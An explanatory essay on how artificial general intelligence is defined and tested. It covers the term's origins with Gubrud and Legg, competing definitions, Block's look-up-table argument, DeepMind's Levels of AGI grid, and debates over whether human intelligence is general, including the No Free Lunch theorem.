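# Defining AGI: measurable tests, human-level intelligence and claims of arrival

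## What does artificial general intelligence mean, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose intelligence extends across many kinds of task. Most AI software lacks this breadth. A spam filter, for example, cannot plan a journey or learn a card game. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies have made AGI their goal, but researchers disagree about how broad such a machine's intelligence would have to be and how well it would have to perform. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there" after the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that he named no definition or test, and added that no generally accepted test exists.

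### Origin of the term

The older term, "artificial intelligence", comes from a grant proposal that the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote with three colleagues for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says it was a marketing term from the start. McCarthy needed one label for a varied set of research problems and wanted some distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Some of the scientists at Dartmouth would have preferred "complex information processing". McCarthy and his colleagues still had a broad ambition, conjecturing in the proposal that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence.

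Over the following decades, AI researchers succeeded mostly at single tasks. The best-known example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "AGI" became popular among people who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative". She thinks it divided the field into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, although some of the supposedly trivial work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

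The first known use of the term was in 1997, when Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper warning that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. By artificial general intelligence Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need a human mind. These systems had to be able to replace people in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle, but they did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition in its own history of the term but leaves out the words "industrial or military", which hides the fact that Gubrud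 was thinking about labour and war.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad capabilities, at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative. He later told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates it to "2002 or so" and says he didn't much love the phrase but found it better than the alternatives. He then spread it through the book and a series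 of conferences.

Two older phrases were available, "strong AI" and "human-level AI". The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel thought its natural opposite, "weak AI", belittled programs like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one, and Goertzel did not want the name of an engineering project to imply an answer to that question. McCarthy and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson preferred "human-level AI", according to the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*. That phrase makes the standard of comparison clear, but Goertzel thinks the standard is a poor one. He told the science writer George Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

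Goertzel himself acknowledged that the new name also had weaknesses. No real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others, and nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

The meaning of AGI has since drifted. Goertzel and his colleagues expected AGI to come before superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), reports that the two ideas have lately fused. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or want to know whether the machine is conscious. No regulator or academic community controls the term, as the newsletter essay *AGI is what you want it to be* notes.

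### Concepts used in describing and testing AI

Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as an email spam filter. Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do or learn to do. An office assistant who drafts letters, books flights and calms angry customers is far more general than a ticket machine. Performance is how well a system does a given task, and it is separate from generality. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else, while the first large language models, as Musser notes, were general but barely articulate.

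In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind turned these two dimensions into a grid called Levels of AGI. They defined performance as the "depth" of a system's capabilities and generality as their "breadth" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, ranks near the top of the grid for performance but still counts as narrow. The grid has no single line separating AGI from everything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers this partly an advantage, because a graded scale makes it harder to change the standard after a system has met it.

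A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to predict text, as a phone keyboard does on a smaller scale when it suggests the next word of a message. Today's general-purpose AI systems build on LLMs. Training a model to predict text leads to broad abilities because the model has to learn a fair amount about chemistry and law to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment well. Agüera y Arcas goes further and argues that a machine that has mastered language could go on to perform an unlimited range of tasks.

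Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An LLM's score usually reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on one benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9% with another that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Burnell and colleagues liken crediting the model with gains from a harness to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use.

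To define a term operationally is to name a procedure for measuring it. For example, a fever can be defined as a reading of 38 °C or more on a thermometer. Two people who follow this procedure will agree on who has a fever, even if they have different theories of illness. They may still disagree about whether 38 °C is the right threshold, which the definition does not settle. Much of the dispute over AGI is about whether anyone can write such a definition for general intelligence, and what it would leave out.

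One obstacle is that AI systems have jagged profiles, meaning they are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. As *agi (disambiguation)* puts it, AI discovered new proteins before it could count the r's in "strawberry". People's abilities are uneven too, but anyone who can do advanced biochemistry can normally count letters, so an employer can safely infer the easy skill from the hard one, an inference that fails for AI systems. Gubrud partly anticipated this in 1997, when he wrote that AI would probably evolve through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

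### Four kinds of definition

Current definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they count, and most of them count one of four things.

Some definitions of AGI are based on human mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and perception. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a machine to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test this by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a machine could meet their definition without being able to do any particular job.

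But a machine might do well on tests because its training material contained the answers or something close to them. François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", or how efficiently it learns new tasks. His definition takes into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though both would be expected to do equally well in a tournament.

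OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", regardless of how the systems learned or whether their abilities resemble a person's. Gubrud's definition was a forerunner of this one that also covered military work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that OpenAI's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) more bluntly calls the definitions that AI vendors use political instruments. That is a fair warning, since OpenAI defined the goal it is trying to reach, but a definition can serve its author's interests and still identify something worth measuring.

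Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without reference to humans, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment might be a board game, a warehouse or a stock market. Goertzel and Pennachin's book had required AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", but Legg and Hutter dropped such conditions because a machine may reach its goals without human mental processes. Their definition is highly abstract, and *Pathways to AGI* objects that an agent that is very general in theory may not be able to work within human society and its institutions.

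The formulas of Chollet and of Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a matter of degree. Neither includes a cut-off for AGI, so anyone using them to decide whether a system qualifies has to add one. The definitions based on adults' abilities and on paid work already include a cut-off, which their proponents have to justify.

Other writers classify the definitions differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) maps them with one axis running from what a system can do to how well it can learn, which puts OpenAI and Chollet near opposite ends. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also finds four families, but one of them is definitions that list capabilities. It objects that a collection of narrow abilities is not obviously general intelligence and that the list is never complete, which applies directly to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues.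 A few people hold that no performance would be enough without subjective experience, a condition that none of the four kinds includes.

Whether GPT-4, the LLM that OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. Microsoft researchers examined it that year and judged it an early but incomplete version of AGI. *AGI is what you want it to be* takes AGI to mean "an AI system that is generally useful" and concludes that, by that definition, AGI has already arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27% on a scale where 100% is AGI. It also fell short of the standard in OpenAI's own charter, because it did not outperform people at most paid work. The disagreement was over what performance counts as AGI, with no serious dispute about which questions GPT-4 could answer. This leaves open whether testing a system against a measurable definition reveals anything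 about the system, or only which definition was chosen.

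## Does the word "artificial" add anything?

In its neutral sense, "artificial" means only that people made something, whatever it can do. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence applies equally to a person, a dog and a program, because it measures only how well an agent reaches its goals. If that is the right way to judge intelligence, then AGI is general intelligence in a machine, and "general" is the hard word to define. Several philosophers object that how a system came to behave as it does affects what its behaviour proves.

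### Two meanings of "artificial"

"Artificial" can also mean "imitation". The philosopher Robert Sokolowski's *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (1988) explains the difference by comparing artificial light, which is real light that people produce, with artificial flowers, which are paper made to look like flowers. People who believe that AI systems think use "artificial" as in artificial light, and people who believe the thinking is an illusion use it as in artificial flowers.

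Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, found that his dictionary defined "artificial" as man-made but also listed "sham" and "spurious" among its synonyms. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) used the word neutrally for anything man-made, including corn and cattle, because farmers had bred them for human purposes. He noted that jewellers use different words for the two ideas. They call glass coloured to look like sapphire "artificial" and a manufactured stone that is chemically indistinguishable from sapphire "synthetic". Simon's research group had preferred phrases such as "simulation of cognitive processes", but the dictionary also gave "counterfeit" as a meaning of "simulate". He expected that people would eventually get used to "artificial intelligence" and stop mocking it.

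A chemist can test whether a stone is sapphire, but it is harder to test for thought. Sokolowski pointed out that everyone can see aeroplanes fly, so nobody has to prove that they do, but that it can be hard to tell thinking from reciting by rote, even in conversation with another person. Someone who knows a machine only through text on a screen may be like someone who sees paper flowers only from the one angle at which they look real. He concluded that anyone who calls a machine intelligent needs an argument about what thinking is, as well as evidence that the machine converses well.

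Sokolowski himself argued that AI continues something that began with writing. Travellers can still read a neon hotel sign after the person who put it up has left, so writing already allows thought to have effects without the thinker. He reasoned that if AI can transform writing, it is more like artificial light than artificial flowers. The analogy is limited, however, because the sign conveys a thought that its owner had, and the dispute is about whether a machine can have thoughts of its own.

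### The case that the word adds little

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth (2023) separate whether something is natural or artificial from whether it is real or fake. Their example is a tsunami. An earthquake can cause a natural one, and a bomb exploded in the ocean could cause an artificial one that would be just as real. A computer-generated wave in a film would be artificial and fake, and a mirage that looked like a tsunami would be natural and fake.

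Poole and Mackworth argue that intelligence is unusual because it has no fake version. In their view, only external behaviour defines intelligence, so "if an agent behaves intelligently, it is intelligent". Artificial intelligence would therefore be real intelligence made by people. A program and a person who could do all the same things would be equally intelligent, and the word "artificial" would describe only the origin of the program's intelligence.

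The word "artificial" still has one modest use, which is to exclude people from the category. If biologists are right that animals are a kind of machine, then defining AGI as "a machine with general intelligence" would include most human adults, and AGI would have existed before computers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artificial intelligence avoids this by restricting the term to intelligence that is "made, not grown". It quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who also wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner" from the machines he was discussing. This restriction doesn't set a standard for the machines that remain.

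In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2026) responds to a Nature article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that current AI systems have general intelligence. Magnus objects to their slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". According to Magnus, people who meant something more ambitious than machine learning needed a separate term only because all sorts of machine learning were by then routinely called "AI", partly for marketing reasons. This included neural networks, which Magnus recalls that people did not call AI in the 1990s.

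The dates do not fit this account very well, since Gubrud and Legg had each coined the term before companies were selling most machine learning as AI. Magnus's explanation is more convincing as an account of why the term later became so popular. In either case, the term kept "artificial" from the old name and added "general" to mark the difference.

Magnus also thinks the new label brought unhelpful associations. Besides the confusion with superintelligence, it calls to mind fictional robots such as C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Chen and his colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but a reader who pictures Commander Data may still expect a body, a personality and superhuman speed, none of which follows from being able to do many kinds of task.

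### Block's look-up table

The best-known argument against defining intelligence by behaviour is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He described a machine that would have this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

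Block first limits the conversation to an hour. English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so many in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which at least one party's remarks make sense and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might answer as one particular person would, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

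When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds every recorded conversation that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. For example, the judge might ask "Do you like opera?" and the machine might reply "Only the short ones." If the judge then types "Which is the shortest?", the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is over. For a longer test, the programmers would need a longer list.

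The machine replies sensibly to everything, but it only matches text against a list. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but the games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

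One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, then even an imaginary machine that has this capacity but lacks intelligence refutes the definition.

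This reply works against a definition, but the size of the table matters a lot to anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence. No real machine can store every conversation, so one that copes with unrestricted conversation must produce many of its replies in a way that needs less storage. Poole and Mackworth write that an unintelligent agent could not fake intelligence on arbitrary topics. Block's example shows that this is not true by definition, but it could still be true of every machine people can build. Block was less confident about that, suggesting that a much smaller table combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

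The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead proposed adding a condition to the definition. A machine would count as intelligent only if it produced sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine.

Block's argument gives a reason to examine how a system processes information, but no reason to make "artificial" part of the test. He says that the machine's apparent intelligence belongs to its programmers, but adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. His objection is that its information processing is too simple, though he admits that he cannot say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires. He also says that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning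 and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. He would likewise accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from human ones.

### Origin as evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the look-up table in an argument that does give weight to a system's origin. He was commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), a post about the article by Chen and his colleagues. The article argues that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replied that people also know they are judging human beings who have normal human brains and, ideally, no phone to consult. He argued that each of us starts from our own case and attributes intelligence to others when we have good reason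 to think they are doing something similar, in a similar way.

Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store grew on a tree, but not if the shopper learns that people have been making convincing fakes. Suppose a shop displays 1,000 objects that look like apples. A shopper who trusts appearances will be right 99.9% of the time if one is wax, but only half the time if 500 are. Looking like an apple is weaker evidence of being one in the second case, even though the definition of an apple and the appearance of the fruit are the same in both.

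Maudlin believes that AI systems call for the same caution, because engineers built them and they never grew up or went to school. He denies that this is prejudice in favour of humans or even of life on Earth. He would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien that behaved as people do, since it would presumably have evolved in a somewhat similar way. He is using inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for all the available information, and he counts a system's history as part of that information.

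The argument is strong where imitation could plausibly explain an LLM's output. Developers train LLMs on vast amounts of human writing, so an LLM that writes a moving letter of condolence may have learned to do so from many similar letters. The argument is weaker for a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, because it cannot be a copy of an earlier proof, whether a person or a machine produced it. Maudlin also cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. That assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen's group disagree about.

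In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) of the University of Florence makes a related argument. He objects that Chen and his colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs. The concept of intelligence comes from human beings, he writes, and nobody fully understands how human minds produce their behaviour. LLMs, by contrast, are designed systems whose operating principle, the statistical optimisation of text prediction, is known even when the steps behind a particular answer are hard to trace. Vannacci thinks that principle is enough to explain what LLMs do, without reference to understanding. He accepts that AGI may be possible, but he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour to establish it.

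This requirement is too strict, because the mechanism of any working machine accounts for its behaviour, even if the machine is intelligent. By the same standard, human speech would no longer be evidence of intelligence if neuroscientists completely explained how the brain produces it. "Text prediction" also describes what developers train a model to do without specifying how the model does it. A program could predict the next line of a sum by finding the answer in a table or by adding the numbers. Block's argument depends on this kind of difference, and Vannacci's description is too general to capture it.

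Maudlin and Vannacci give reasons to treat a system's origin as evidence about whether it is intelligent, but making origin part of what intelligence means is a further step. Origin is part of what some concepts mean. A perfect forgery of a Vermeer is not a Vermeer, because Vermeer did not paint it. With sapphire, a stone's history may help a buyer guess what it is, but the history no longer matters once a chemist has analysed the stone. Block's cosmic accident suggests that intelligence is more like sapphire, since two machines that worked in exactly the same way would be equally intelligent even if engineers had built only one of them. Maudlin's alien example also supports this comparison, because he treats evolution as evidence of how the alien's mind probably works.

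Chollet's definition of intelligence is a partial exception because it accounts for a system's earlier knowledge and practice, but it doesn't depend on who made the system either. The most practical use of a system's history is to check whether its training data contained the answers to a test, and the maker is irrelevant to that too. An examiner would likewise want to know whether a student had seen the exam in advance.

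## Is general intelligence the same as human-level intelligence?

General intelligence is not the same as human-level intelligence. "General" describes how many kinds of task a system can handle, and "human-level" describes how well it handles them. A chess program that plays like an average club member is human-level at one task but not general. People confuse the two because, until recently, humans were the only known example of general intelligence. Some researchers now deny that humans are a good example, or even that general intelligence exists.

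### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents Google DeepMind's grid for classifying AI systems by performance and generality. The general column covers systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the 2023 paper.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
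|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
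| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. To rate a system's written English, for example, a tester would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English, and the 50th percentile would be the middle of that group. A general system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, which is why ChatGPT was only at Level 1 even though it was Competent at short essays and simple programs.

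Morris and colleagues put a calculator at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI, though its performance at arithmetic would otherwise put it at Level 5. Chess engines are near the bottom of the table, in the narrow column, with Deep Blue at Level 4 and Stockfish, a later program that plays better than any human, at Level 5. The early LLMs are near the top, in the general column, because they could attempt almost any task in words but did most of them poorly.

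Morris and colleagues did not place a person on the grid, because they used people as the standard for measuring systems. A typical nurse would be at about Level 2 for everyday tasks such as reading a letter or planning a journey. If she had never studied tax law, programming or Portuguese, she would be far below the median skilled adult in all three. Her overall level therefore depends on how many specialist tasks are on the list. Morris and colleagues left open both the list and the share of its tasks that a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but less than 100%, since individual people also fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent.

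Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the LLMs of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. In his view, how capable a system is is a separate question from whether it is general. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth has to come with a measure of performance, and that a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct falls short.

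Some minimum level of capability does seem necessary, since otherwise a program that answered every question at random would be perfectly general. But the minimum need not be the human level. Goertzel considers that level arbitrary because he sees no reason to think that people are the most intelligent things possible. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd agrees that breadth and capability are both continuous scales and that any line across them is somewhat arbitrary, but he still thinks the human level is a natural place to draw it. He argues that AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce. This difference in effects is a good reason to care when machines reach the human level, but it does not make "human-level" part of the meaning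 of "general".

### Which humans, which tasks and under what conditions?

To test whether a machine is human-level, people first have to choose a reference group, a list of tasks and the conditions under which people do them. For example, the average adult cannot translate a Portuguese contract into English, and neither can most educated adults, so a machine that produced even a rough summary would be ahead of them. The median professional translator would set a much higher standard, and the best legal translator a higher one still. Humanity as a whole can translate between thousands of languages, which no individual can do.

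Shane Legg uses two of these standards. In an interview reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, he defined "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg expected full AGI to come three to six years after minimal AGI. Two people who agree about the pace of progress could therefore give dates for "AGI" that are years apart.

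Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and compare ten abilities. Others require a machine that can do anything a human can do. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 essay, objects that "any human" includes Einstein, so a machine would have to be a genius in every field to qualify, a standard that almost no person, perhaps none, would meet. The essay proposes that "strong AGI" should mean a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer. It would use "superintelligence" for a machine that matched the best humans at everything.

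Even the lower standard excludes many people if it applies to every task at once, since someone who writes well may be bad at reading maps. Some commenters on the essay still preferred a demanding definition. One argued that the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities most people lack, and that a machine without those abilities is not what people feared when they warned about AGI. Another pointed out that most people do not know the rules of chess, yet everyone would expect an AGI to play a reasonable game. This commenter suggested comparing machines with the median person after a month of training in each task, which seems fairer because it tests what people can learn as well as what they already know.

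Todd prefers skilled people as the reference group because employers do not hire at random. This makes sense for deciding whether a machine could do a particular job. But a machine that has to match accountants at accounting, nurses at nursing and translators at translation is being compared with a whole workforce. Failing that test would not show that its intelligence was less general than any one person's.

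Whether a system counts as AGI can depend as much on the tasks chosen as on the people it is compared with. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would require a robot. Morris and colleagues counted physical skills as a bonus but did not require them, so a system with no body could meet their standard for AGI and fail Marcus's.

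Tools and time also change what a person can do. One reader of Todd's essay noted that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with the software Mathematica. Morris and colleagues suggest matching the conditions to real life. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The right conditions depend on the purpose, but a claim that a machine is "human-level" cannot be checked until someone specifies them.

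### The argument that humans are specialised

These comparisons all assume that human intelligence is general. Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reject this assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked at Meta for many years, made the same point earlier in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He said his colleagues used the term "advanced machine intelligence" instead of AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

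Goldfeder and colleagues think the usual reasoning is circular because people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. These skills feel easier to us than chess but are harder to program, which is known as Moravec's paradox.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers now play far better than Carlsen, and writing a program that does so is not especially difficult. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. LeCun has explained that people lack the memory to search through the many possible sequences of moves.

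The example is convincing evidence about the level of human ability but offers little evidence about its breadth. A decathlete may lose to a specialist in all ten events and still be the better all-round athlete. Carlsen loses to Stockfish at chess, but he can also cook, drive and hold a conversation, which Stockfish cannot do. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention only briefly, is a better example for their case because some animals can do it and people largely cannot.

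They propose that a useful definition must be feasible, so that a machine could meet it in theory; consistent, so that anything that meets it really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because it covers every environment a computer could simulate. They reject the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Chollet as inconsistent because both use human intelligence as the model of generality.

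The way they apply feasibility and consistency rules out almost any definition of AGI. They would reject a definition that covers every task as infeasible, and one that covers fewer as not truly general. But people rarely use "general" to mean "covering everything". A doctor who treats a wide range of illnesses is called a general practitioner, even though they send some patients to specialists.

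The table in which Goldfeder and colleagues apply their criteria also mistakenly lists OpenAI's definition twice, in the same words. One row attributes it to Morris and colleagues, who only quoted it, and rejects it as inconsistent because it covers only work with economic value. The other attributes it to OpenAI and rejects it as impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. These verdicts do not contradict each other, since a definition can have both faults and Goldfeder and colleagues say they give only one per row. But the table has seven rows for six definitions, which makes the survey look slightly broader than it is.

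### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that true generality is infeasible, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the finding that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. There are several such theorems, the first of which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. They show that all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

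For learning from examples, the theorem can be written as

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

Here A and B are any two learning algorithms, d is the data they learn from, and Φ is their expected error on cases outside the data. E is the average over all possible rules connecting inputs to outputs, with every rule equally likely. The result also depends on some common conditions about how errors are scored.

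For example, suppose a bakery has been open ten mornings in a row and a customer wants to predict whether it will open on the eleventh. There are 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible records of eleven open or closed mornings. Only two of them begin with ten open mornings, and one ends with the bakery open and the other with it closed. If all 2,048 records are equally likely, "open" is no better a prediction than "closed", and past mornings don't help a person or a machine predict the next one.

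Most of the world, including bakeries, does not behave like this. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorem absurd for real situations, and notes that taking it seriously would make all general learning futile. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version that shows how much the result depends on the choice of problems. When every problem in a finite set is equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that for each problem in the set, every version made by shuffling which outputs go with which inputs is also in the set.

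Finding the hottest place on a weather map is an example. On a real map, neighbouring places have similar temperatures, so a program that keeps moving towards warmer places will usually do well. If someone shuffled the temperatures at random, Oslo might be hotter than Cairo, and the program would do no better than guessing. The theorem applies to a set that includes all the shuffled maps, but real weather never produces most of them. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

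In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real problems have enough in common for one learner to handle many of them. They measured how simple data is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. Real data sets can usually be shortened a great deal.

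Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The rearranged tables looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still found patterns and predicted better than chance. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a flexible learner with a preference for simple explanations can therefore do well on a wide range of real problems. They also point out that one type of neural network, the transformer, is now used for many tasks that once needed separate, specially designed programs.

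Wolpert cautions that showing real problems are not all equally likely does not show that any particular algorithm suits them. An algorithm does well only if its assumptions match the problems it meets, and it must do correspondingly worse on others. The case for broad learners therefore needs evidence such as Goldblum's experiments and cannot rest on mathematics alone. The theorem rules out a learner that beats every other on all conceivable problems, but none of the usual definitions of AGI requires one.

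Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that does not need the theorem. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist should do better at any given task. This would be decisive if each task had to be learned separately, but skills overlap. A child who learns to read can use the skill in history, cookery and law. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but note that it can also harm performance when they compete. They cite AlphaFold, which made great advances by concentrating on the structure of proteins, and conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They allow one exception, for a system that directs each task to the right specialised part, but this is a large exception because such a system could still be general as a whole.

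### General or universal intelligence?

The argument became a public dispute in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence made no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk wrote that Hassabis was right.

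Hassabis argued that the brain is general in roughly the way that a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. He said the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He did not claim that people have universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which is the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Hassabis found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

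Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and say that even if it were, limited time, memory and attention would still restrict people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

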